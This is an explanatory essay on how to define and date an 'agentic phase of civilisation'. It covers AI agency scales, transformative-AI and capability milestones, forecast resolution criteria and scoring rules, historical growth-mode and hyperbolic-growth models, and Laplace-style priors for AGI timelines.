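# Forecasting when an agentic phase of civilisation might arrive, and why such forecasts are hard to test

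## What is an agentic phase of civilisation, and what would count as its arrival?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions with little supervision. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks for help baking a good chocolate cake tonight. An agent would work out the ingredients, find vendors, have everything delivered and supply a printed recipe, whereas an ordinary chatbot would only give the recipe. Some writers expect agents to take over most of a society's important cognitive work, such as programming, accounting, legal drafting, research and planning. Some expect this to happen within a few years, others within decades.

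"Agentic phase of civilisation" is not an established term and has no accepted definition. People who appear to be arguing about the same event may variously mean the spread of a type of software, an economic upheaval on the scale of industrialisation, or AI that outperforms the best human researchers. The phase began in 2024 under the loosest of these meanings and may never begin under the strictest, so anyone who forecasts a date has to define the phase first.

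### Agency as a matter of degree

Traditional AI research defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that this definition includes even a thermostat. Researchers who work on language models use the word more narrowly, and many of them treat agency as a spectrum. They consider a system more agentic if it can handle a complex and changing environment, pursue complex goals without instructions on how to reach them, and work with less supervision from its user.

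Shavit and colleagues split "agenticness" into four components: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, and independent execution. A rule-based customer-service system has little adaptability because it fails on any request its designers did not foresee. A car that can drive itself in some conditions has more independent execution than one that always needs a driver. Shavit and colleagues saw no clear line between agents and the chatbots of 2023.

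*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses a similar scheme, grading systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity and generality. The language models it grades are long out of date, but their grades show how the scales work.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
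|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo, a self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The systems rank differently from column to column. AlphaGo has a higher grade than ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy but lower grades for everything else. The Waymo car leads or ties in every column except generality, because it can only drive. To answer "when will AI be agentic?", a forecaster must first choose a column and a level.

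The efficacy column also matters for dating the arrival of an agentic phase, because efficacy depends heavily on the tools and permissions that people give a system. The same model can have very different profiles in two workplaces. One bank may let it recommend trades, while another may let it execute them. The arrival of an agentic phase therefore depends partly on what people permit, so laboratory tests cannot settle whether it has arrived.

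A definition of the agentic phase also has to specify how little supervision the systems need. At level 3 on the autonomy scale, a system handles most tasks alone but relies on the person in charge for critical decisions. At level 4 it handles everything alone in certain circumstances, and at level 5 it needs no oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that level 5 is undesirable unless the system is tightly contained, well aligned and limited in its abilities. A forecaster who ties the agentic phase to level 5 is therefore predicting something that people may refuse to allow.

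Even the word "agentic" has no settled meaning. An expert group of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it over long periods, according to the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* By that definition, a single agent that ran a firm's accounts for a year would be an AI agent but not agentic AI. The broader sense, in which one agent is enough, is more common and more useful here.

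### Agents in a longer history of intelligence

One way to frame an agentic phase is as the latest in a long series of leaps in intelligence. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps came from new forms of collective thinking rather than better individual brains, and they reject the idea of a single machine mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone. On their account, primate intelligence grew with group size, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some of that knowledge into institutions. They describe a Sumerian grain accounting system as functionally more intelligent than the scribe who ran it without understanding its role in the wider economy.

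In their view, AI agents extend the series because agents can copy themselves, hand subtasks to the copies and recombine the results, and because people and agents already work in mixed teams, which the authors call centaurs. The experimental support comes from their own work on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models' written reasoning resembled a debate among several points of view, and their accuracy on hard problems improved when the researchers amplified this pattern.

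That finding about how models reason is interesting, but it is weak evidence that a society has entered a new period. Yet Evans and colleagues conclude that the intelligence explosion is "already here", citing the debates inside reasoning models, mixed human-AI workflows, agents that split and collaborate, and new constitutional questions. They name no quantity or threshold, and it is hard to think of an observation from 2026 that would have required them to write "not yet". The thesis may still be a good reading of history, but it could not have been tested as a forecast.

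Their picture also differs from the usual one in that humans remain in the loop throughout. The period they describe could be fully under way while people closely supervised every agent, which is more or less the opposite of what most forecasters of an agentic phase have in mind.

Astrobiologists have a related idea called planetary intelligence. A planet has it when collective knowledge operates across the whole planet and feeds back into how its air, water and living things interact. The idea includes four successive stages: a young biosphere, a mature biosphere, an immature "technosphere" (the planetary activity of technology) and a mature technosphere. Earth now has an immature technosphere, because human industry changes the climate without regulating the change. The international response to the damage that CFC gases did to the ozone layer is an early hint of the mature stage.

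This scale measures whether a civilisation can maintain the conditions it depends on. A society could hand all its office work to agents and remain at the immature stage, or reach maturity without any agents. So although planetary intelligence is a plausible candidate for a "phase of civilisation", predicting when it will arrive would not tell us when the agentic phase will.

Less ambitious historical labels are easy to find. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) divides the history of AI into stages and dates the rise of agentic AI to "2024 and beyond". (The same passage dates ChatGPT's public release to 2021, but it was released in November 2022.) A stage in this sense begins when a kind of product appears, whether or not anybody depends on it.

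### Transformative AI

The economic framing starts from consequences. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy introduced its term "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Roughly, it means AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of these ways:

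- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of total world wages.
- AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself become the main driver of such a transition.

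The condition on jobs and wages comes closest to describing an agentic phase, and it includes a number. But it concerns what AI is capable of doing, so it would be met as soon as such systems existed, even if employers hesitated for years to use them. The condition on surveillance and weapons could be met without agents that do office work. Karnofsky himself called the detailed version far from precise.

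Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who meet the definition of transformative AI take it to mean a much smaller change than intended, such as the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, find it far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to cause change comparable to the industrial revolution.

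Growth in output is easier to measure. Output doubles in a little over 23 years at 3% annual growth, and in about 2.6 years at 30%. A forecaster could define the transformation as a year in which world output grows by 30%, and official statistics would eventually show whether it had happened. But agents might do most desk work while building, farming and nursing held growth back, and a boom might have some other cause.

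### Milestones of capability

Forecasters who work on near-term dates mostly prefer milestones that describe what an AI system can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two such milestones in its post *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026). A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

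These definitions are much more precise than "comparable to the industrial revolution", but it is still hard to observe when they have been met. The test for SAR is a hypothetical choice that no company is likely to face in that form, so outsiders would have to infer the answer from the company's hiring, spending and pace of progress. SAR also covers only one occupation, in a handful of firms. TED-AI covers nearly every cognitive occupation, but like the wage condition above, it concerns what AI is able to do, and a society can be slow to put that ability to use.

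Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI with the general abilities of a human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) makes the term more precise by breaking it into abilities that can be tested separately, including storing new memories, retrieving them without making things up, processing images and sound, and working quickly. This makes claims about AGI easier to check, but the resulting profile describes a model rather than a civilisation.

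*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also notes that, in theory, a system could have superhuman cognitive ability without planning autonomously or pursuing long-range goals. The paper still predicts that the most influential systems will be autonomous agents, because people have economic and practical reasons to take humans out of the process. That seems likely, but anyone who treats a capability milestone as the start of an agentic phase is relying on this prediction about incentives.

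People mean different things by an AI "timeline", and by late 2026 this had become a nuisance even for those who follow the subject daily. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, listed some of the meanings: the time until a system has particular capabilities, until AI has some effect on the physical world, until AI research runs without humans, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AIs are visibly in charge, or until everyone is dead. Answers in expert surveys also shift by decades when the wording of the milestone changes.

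### A working definition, and the world of December 2026

For forecasting dates, a suitable definition of an agentic phase is a period in which AI agents do most of a society's economically important cognitive work with little supervision. This differs from SAR, TED-AI and the wage condition because it refers to work that agents actually do, and from the centaurs of Evans and colleagues because the agents work with little supervision. It sets no condition on growth, the climate or who is in charge.

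Whether the agentic phase has arrived depends on what counts as arrival. If it only requires products that act towards goals with minimal oversight, it arrived around 2024, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance*. Evans and colleagues say that a new social form of intelligence has also arrived, which would be enough under a different definition.

The agentic phase has not arrived by the capability milestones. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, who are among the forecasters with the earliest dates, still expected SAR to come later, probably in 2027. Living standards have also not yet changed as much as they did in the industrial revolution, as shown in Muehlhauser's charts. Whether the wage condition has been met is harder to judge. AI falls short if we count jobs, because many of the world's jobs are physical. It may come closer if we count wages, because cognitive work is better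 paid, but nobody has tested whether current systems can do a sample of tasks representing half of world wages without help and at the same cost as human workers.

Under the working definition, society as a whole also fairly clearly hasn't entered an agentic phase, since employers still pay people to do or oversee most cognitive work. The answer is less clear for smaller units. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. This doesn't establish whether agents do most of the cognitive work at Anthropic, because a laboratory could double its pace with agents doing 40% of the work or 90%, depending on which parts were slow before.

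Adoption figures leave a similar gap. The OECD reports that nearly half of the respondents to a survey by Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, use AI agents or plan to. That figure doesn't distinguish between programmers who let an agent tidy one file a week, those who hand over entire projects, and those who only plan to start using agents.

### What a vague criterion allows

Suppose that in 2016 someone had predicted an agentic phase "by about 2030" without specifying what would count as one. That person could have claimed success in 2024, when agent products spread, and again in 2026, citing the intelligence explosion that is already here. If SAR arrives in 2027, they could cite that too. Someone who predicted the 2050s could also claim success in 2055, by describing all these events as forerunners and the latest economic statistics as the real arrival.

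Choosing the criterion for arrival after the fact can more than double a forecaster's chance of being right. Suppose there are four possible criteria, each with a 30% chance of being met by the forecast date. A forecaster who commits to one beforehand has a 30% chance of being right. A forecaster who waits and picks whichever was met is wrong only if all four fail. If the criteria are independent, the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so the second forecaster is right about 76% of the time without knowing any more than the first. Real criteria for AI tend to be met together, so the advantage would be smaller, but it would not disappear.

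In 2016, Karnofsky put at least a 10% probability on transformative AI by 2036. If most readers took the term to mean a much smaller change, as Muehlhauser found, then Karnofsky and his readers could look at the same world in 2036 and disagree in good faith about whether transformative AI had arrived.

The remedy is to write down resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast event has occurred, before anyone knows the answer. For the working definition, the question might be "In what year before 2047, if any, will AI agents first do most of the economically important cognitive work in the United States with little supervision?"

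1. **Work.** Before the question opens, its authors publish a list of tasks from occupations whose output is mainly information or decisions. They weight each task by the wages that employers paid for it in 2025, and the weights never change.
2. **Sample.** Each year a survey team draws 1,000 tasks at random in proportion to those weights, and finds out who or what did each one in a randomly chosen workplace.
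3. **Supervision.** A task counts as an agent's if people spent no more than 10% of the time that a skilled worker would need to do it alone on instructing, checking and correcting the agent.
4. **Threshold.** The phase has begun if agents did at least 54% of the sampled tasks in two consecutive years. The earlier of the two is the year of arrival.
5. **Disputes.** Three adjudicators, whom the authors name in advance, settle unclear cases by majority. If the survey stops before it has given an answer, the question is void.

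Closing a firm's monthly accounts might take a skilled accountant 20 hours. If an agent does it and a person spends 90 minutes on instructions and checks, the human share is 7.5% and the task counts. It would not count if the checks took four hours, because the human share would be 20%. The threshold is 54% rather than 50% because a random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a result just above 50% could be due to chance.

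The weights are fixed so that work still counts after agents take it over. If agents take over bookkeeping and firms stop hiring bookkeepers, bookkeeping disappears from the wage statistics, and the work people still do starts to look like all of cognitive work. If the weights were updated to match, the agents' share might never reach half. Karnofsky guarded against this too, by specifying the jobs of 2016.

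These rules are open to many objections. A list of tasks from 2025 will look outdated in 2046, and it leaves out all work that agents invent. The 10% limit is arbitrary, and a limit of 25% would probably give an earlier date. The survey also needs funding every year. But two people who disagree about the future could both agree to these rules today, which the phrase "agentic phase" alone does not allow.

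### Dates as probabilities

If arrival is defined as a recognisable event, a forecaster can state a timeline in the technical sense of a probability distribution over dates. For example, a forecaster might put 20% on arrival before 2030, 40% on the 2030s, 20% on 2040 to 2059, and 20% on 2060 or later, or never.

The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Here the total reaches 20% at the start of 2030 and needs another 30 points. If the 40 points for the 2030s are spread evenly, at 4 a year, that takes seven and a half years, so the median is the middle of 2037. A median is a convenient summary and a lossy one, since this forecaster also gives a one-in-five chance to a date before 2030. Medians move, too. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for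 an "Automated Coder" had gone from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. (The milestone is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.)

A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. In the example, the hazard for 2030 is 4 points out of the 80 that remain, or 5%. By 2039 only 44 points remain, so the hazard is about 9%. If the hazard instead stayed at 5% a year, the chance of arrival within ten years would be about 40%, and the median would fall in the fourteenth year.

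Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases called the reference class. Choosing which cases to include can matter more than counting them. If 6 of 30 comparable technologies spread through the economy within 20 years of their first sale, the base rate is 20%. If someone argues that only 10 of the 30 are truly comparable, and 4 of those spread that quickly, the base rate doubles to 40%.

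A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. If they give each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 should occur. If only 50 do, the forecaster was overconfident. Calibration is measured across many forecasts, so a single event is little evidence of it.

The Brier score applies to a single forecast. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

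The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse and equal to the score for answering 50% to everything.

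## What do earlier transitions in human history suggest about timing?

If an agentic phase would change society as much as farming or industry did, the spacing of those earlier changes might help to date it. Some writers fit curves to the size of the world economy over thousands or millions of years and use them to estimate when growth should next speed up. Others list milestones in evolution and history and note that the gaps between them shrink. Both methods rely on very few cases. They also date a jump in output or complexity, which may not happen in the year agents take over most cognitive work.

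### Growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) describes the past two million years as a series of growth modes. World output doubles at a roughly fixed pace within each mode, and then a fairly short transition leads to a much faster pace. Hanson used estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long, who derived the older figures from population size. Hanson replaced the very oldest figures with newer population estimates, some based on genetic evidence.

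He then looked for a few exponential curves that would jointly reproduce the data. In his preferred version, if the old mode alone would produce x and the new one y, total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1 the two simply add up, a large a gives a sudden switch, and an a close to zero gives a very slow one. In the draft that Hanson revised in May 2000, a is 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, so the industrial revolution was by far the more gradual. These are the fitted modes, with the speed-ups worked out from the doubling times:

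| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | – | about 16 |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The first row measures brain size, which Hanson includes because it seems to be what was growing before human economies existed. The 6.3 years for industry is the doubling time that the world economy is supposed to be approaching. When he wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, which he explained by saying that the transition to industry was only half complete.

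Hanson estimated the speed of the next mode by assuming that it would outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the world economy.

Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by assuming that industry would last for as many doublings as an earlier mode did. The foraging and farming counts gave 1996 and 1976, when no such transition happened, and the brain-era count gave 2072. When he counted only the doublings of the dominant mode itself, the dates were 2067, 2075 and 2120. A simpler model, which adds four exponentials, gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. The dates in this draft span about two centuries. In a separate 1998 essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he used a theory about the supply of investment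 and arrived at roughly 2150.

Hanson also tested his models on data that stopped in 1900. The four-exponential model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the true figure of 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

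In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson counted nine doublings for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, and wrote that another transition seemed overdue. If industry lasted for 16 doublings, as the brain era did, the transition would come in about 2075.

A date estimated from the average length of past eras depends heavily on which eras are included. The three completed eras lasted 9, 7 and 16 doublings, or 10.7 on average. If industry had reached ten doublings by 2008 and needed 15 years for each further one, it would have reached 10.7 in 2018. Leaving out the brain era, which was not an economy, lowers the average to 8 and moves the date to 1978. Leaving out farming instead moves the date to 2045. If the lengths of eras follow a bell curve, an 80% prediction interval based on these three cases runs from roughly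 the 1860s to the 2170s.

A revised guess about how many people lived a million years ago can also move the predicted date. An earlier version of Hanson's fit, quoted in the mailing-list message *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, had foragers doubling every 130,000 years and gave their era only 5.3 doublings. Using 5.3 instead of 9 in the average above moves the predicted transition from 2018 to about 2000.

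Hanson's model at least makes a prediction that could fail. In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects that within a century or so the economy will switch to doubling every month or faster, and that the switch will take no more than about five years. But an agentic phase could easily arrive without that jump in growth, and the model would then have missed it.

### Continuous acceleration

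Another way to read the same history is as one long acceleration. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They probably chose the day as a joke, but the curve does reach infinity on a finite date.

The blog post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) uses a simplified world to show how a growing population could become infinite by a fixed date. The world has 100 million people in 1 AD, and its population takes 1,000 years to double. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the next ones take 500 years, 250, 125 and so on. These times never add up to more than 2,000 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before 2001. With ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, and the population becomes huge but is finite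 on any given date.

David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applied this idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His data start in 10,000 BCE with $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 each) and end in 2019 with about $74 trillion. The technical companion, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, builds on the equation

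growth rate = s × y^B

where y is output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, and output becomes infinite in finite time. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the previous one.

The economic reason for expecting a positive B is that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. By the same rule, output would grow 49-fold in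 the next generation.

The economist Robert Solow's standard growth models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the society is. Roodman finds that assumption unrealistic over thousands of years. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that in a model closely related to the explosive one, growth settles down if returns to investment diminish even slightly and accelerates to infinity if they increase.

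History also includes plagues and collapses, so Roodman added random shocks to his equation and simulated 10,000 possible futures. In the fitted model, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range covers only the uncertainty in estimating the median from the data. It does not include the variation that random shocks create among possible futures, or the possibility that the equation is wrong.

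Other reasonable choices give very different dates for the explosion. When Roodman included data back to a million years BCE, the median was 2060 if he used every year since 1950 and 2041 if he used only one year per decade. World population alone gave a median of 2175. Output per person gave a median date before 6600 BCE, so the equation clearly does not suit every series. When he ended his preferred series in 2000 instead of 2019, the median was 2031, 16 years earlier.

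It moved because the world economy has grown more slowly since about 1960 than the equation implies. The curve that ends in 2047 has output growing by more than 6% a year in 2019, whereas a doubling between 2000 and 2019 works out at about 3.7%. Suppose we start from that real doubling, which took 19 years, and shorten each later one to 68% of the one before. The remaining doublings take 13 years, 9 years, 6 years and so on, which comes to 41 years in total and puts infinity at about 2060. Hanson's preferred model has the same trouble. Its parameters imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. (De Long's data include an upward adjustment for new and better goods, which may account for part of the difference.)

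Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, which is physically impossible because the economy depends on a limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior. Real innovations also take time to spread, and people change their behaviour when circumstances change, but his equation includes neither effect. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, output fell to zero instead of exploding. He takes the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could shoot up or crash. He considers AI the most plausible route to an explosion, but his equation does not include AI, so 2047 is not an estimate of when any kind of AI will arrive.

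Growth may not have accelerated steadily in the first place. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found that widely used population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an old book. He argues that a one-off jump around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration. In a reply, Paul Christiano agreed that the data before 1500 are poor but thought this should mostly lead people to rely on their prior views. He prefers steady acceleration because it needs fewer parameters than a series of separate growth modes, and because the better data since 1500 show growth speeding up.

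In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman grants that growth may well come in bursts, and that all the bursts may already have happened. He adds that Hanson's modes would lead to much the same outcome as his own curve, since a mode with a doubling time of a few days could give way to the next within days. That is true if the modes keep coming, but a forecaster wants to know whether there will be another one at all.

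### Lists of milestones

In 1995 Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith listed the major evolutionary transitions, including the origins of chromosomes, cells with nuclei, multicellular organisms, animal colonies and human societies with language. In many of these transitions, units that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Several also brought a new way of storing or passing on information, which helps explain why people want to add AI to the list.

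But Szathmáry and Maynard Smith explained how complexity arose and saw no general reason for evolution to produce more of it. Their list also doesn't suggest that another transition is near. Suppose cells with nuclei appeared 1.8 billion years ago, animals 550 million years ago and language 50,000 years ago. The gap between animals and language is about 44% as long as the gap between cells with nuclei and animals. If the next gap shrank in the same proportion, the next transition would be about 240 million years away.

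Lists that mix biology with human history, or use history alone, give much earlier dates. According to Roodman, François Meyer may have been the first to propose a law of acceleration, in 1947. Meyer used four upswings in human development, dated 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between them are 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years. The last gap is 39% as long as the one before, so if the next shrank by the same factor, it would last 256 years and end in 2006. The table repeats this calculation after one small change, always using the last three dates on the list.

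| Change to Meyer's list | Predicted next upswing |
|---|---|
| None | 2006 |
| Move 1750 to 1700 | 1918 |
| Move 1750 to 1800 | 2097 |
| Move 1100 to 1000 | 2113 |
| Leave out 550 BCE | 1825 |
| Leave out 1100 CE | 3089 |

The industrial revolution has no exact starting date, and moving it by 50 years in either direction changes the forecast by about 90 years. Leaving out the upswing of 1100, which many people would not have thought to include, puts the next predicted upswing more than a thousand years later. Historians could argue for any of these changes.

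Even with longer lists of milestones, the forecast date depends on the list. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted milestones from the formation of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. He expects the singularity, a period of extremely rapid technological change, in about 2045. Korotayev, in *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, found that a very simple curve fits Kurzweil's series almost perfectly and goes to infinity around 2029. For a different list, by Panov and Dyakonov, Korotayev's 2017 slides, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, give 2004, which is 25 years earlier and has already passed.

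The close fit is also less impressive than it looks. In Korotayev's curve, the number of milestones per year is roughly 2 divided by the number of years left before the singularity, so between four and five milestones occur each time the remaining time shrinks tenfold. There are as many between 10 billion and 1 billion years before the singularity as between 1,000 and 100 years before it.

An author could easily produce that pattern even if nothing in the world were accelerating. People know far more about the last thousand years than about any thousand years of the Jurassic, and recent inventions seem important because we still use them. Someone who gives the universe, life, prehistory and modern times about equal space will list milestones that crowd together towards the present. A writer in 1900 with the same habit would probably have found a singularity soon afterwards. The physicist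 Theodore Modis tried to reduce the effect of personal taste by merging more than a dozen lists from different sources, and Kurzweil used his data. Merging lists dilutes individual quirks but doesn't remove a bias that all the sources share.

Modis himself drew the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's. He argues that growth in nature follows an S-shaped curve, rising almost exponentially at first, slowing down halfway and then levelling off. In the standard version of this curve, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the room that remains. At 10% of the ceiling, that rate is still 90% of what it was at the start, so early data give little sign of a ceiling. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* likewise accepts that change has accelerated towards a singularity within decades, but considers the trend unlikely to continue. Progress as a whole can continue if new technologies begin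 their own S-curves as old ones level off, but the milestones don't show how long new curves will keep coming.

Some researchers assume rapid acceleration and ask what would follow from it. In *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), the astronomer Michael Garrett uses it to explain why nobody has detected an alien civilisation. He assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming visible from other stars and being replaced by something we could not recognise. That is about 20 doublings, so the civilisation remains visible for about 20 times its technology's doubling time. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026), a shorter paper, puts this period at about 2,000 years if technology doubles every century, 500 years if it doubles every 25 years, 100 years if it doubles every five, and 20 years or less for a civilisation run by superintelligent machines.

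Garrett picks these doubling times by analogy with human history and recent progress in AI. He has no observations of other civilisations from which to estimate them. Our failure to detect any would fit his model, but it would also fit a galaxy in which technological life is very rare. His papers therefore show what fast progress would imply, but they are not evidence that progress on Earth will be fast.

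### Are a few cases better than none?

Most people who use these comparisons know how weak they are. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky concedes that there are no very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern, but still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. Hanson thinks it would be foolish either to be confident that the patterns will continue or to ignore them. Roodman appeals to work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that experts predict better when they also consider how similar cases turned out.

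*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), makes a more modest version of the case. It argues that even someone who distrusts every specific model knows that growth has sped up a great deal over history, and should therefore give some probability to its happening again. This seems right, and it is a good answer to anyone who dismisses another acceleration because growth has been steady for as long as we can remember. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, but two centuries is a short time compared with the farming era.

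The probability of another transition is much harder to estimate. Growth has clearly accelerated twice in the past 10,000 years, with farming and with industry. That is a rate of 0.02% a year, or about 2% for the next century. But Hanson counts the same two transitions in about 27 doublings of world output, which is 7% per doubling. If output keeps doubling every 19 years, it will double about five more times in a century, and the chance of another transition is about one in three.

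Hanson's reason to prefer the second calculation is that a larger economy makes more attempts to find a new way of growing, so it should find one sooner. This theory of why transitions happen is plausible, but two transitions are too few to test it.

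## What do the histories of other technologies suggest, and which comparison should be used?

Jumps in the growth of the whole economy are rare, but there are hundreds of past inventions and research programmes to compare with. Some show how long researchers took to reach an ambitious goal, and others show how long people took to reorganise their work around an invention. Both delays matter for an agentic phase, because someone has to build agents that are good enough and employers then have to hand work over to them.

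### Ambitious research goals

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people treat as the start of AI research. Each year this person hears how much research effort and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks how likely they should think AGI is in the years ahead. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

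He begins with the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumed that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally plausible. After N sunrises in N days, the chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had already seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without.

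For AGI, every year so far counts as a failure. After n failures, the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, the chance for the next year is 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

This is too high, because the rule starts from absurd odds. Before any research has taken place, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. These figures also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. With two-year trials, the chance of success in the first decade falls to 83%, and with one-month trials it rises to 99%.

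Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/m. In the simplest version, this amounts to m imaginary observations before the research began, of which one was a success. After n real failures there is one success among m + n observations, so the chance for the next year is

1/(m + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where m is 2.

The chance of success within k further years takes only a little more work. The next year fails with probability 1 − 1/(m + n), which equals (m + n − 1)/(m + n). If it does fail, n goes up by one, so the year after that fails with probability (m + n)/(m + n + 1), and so on. When we multiply k of these fractions, each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it, and the chance of k more failures is

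(m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

k/(m + n + k − 1)

The years from 1957 to 2026 make 70 failures. For the next 20 years, up to the end of 2046, the formula gives these results:

| m | Chance in the first year of research | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Laplace) | 50% | 1.4% | 22% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.59% | 11% |
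| 300 | 0.33% | 0.27% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 1.8% |

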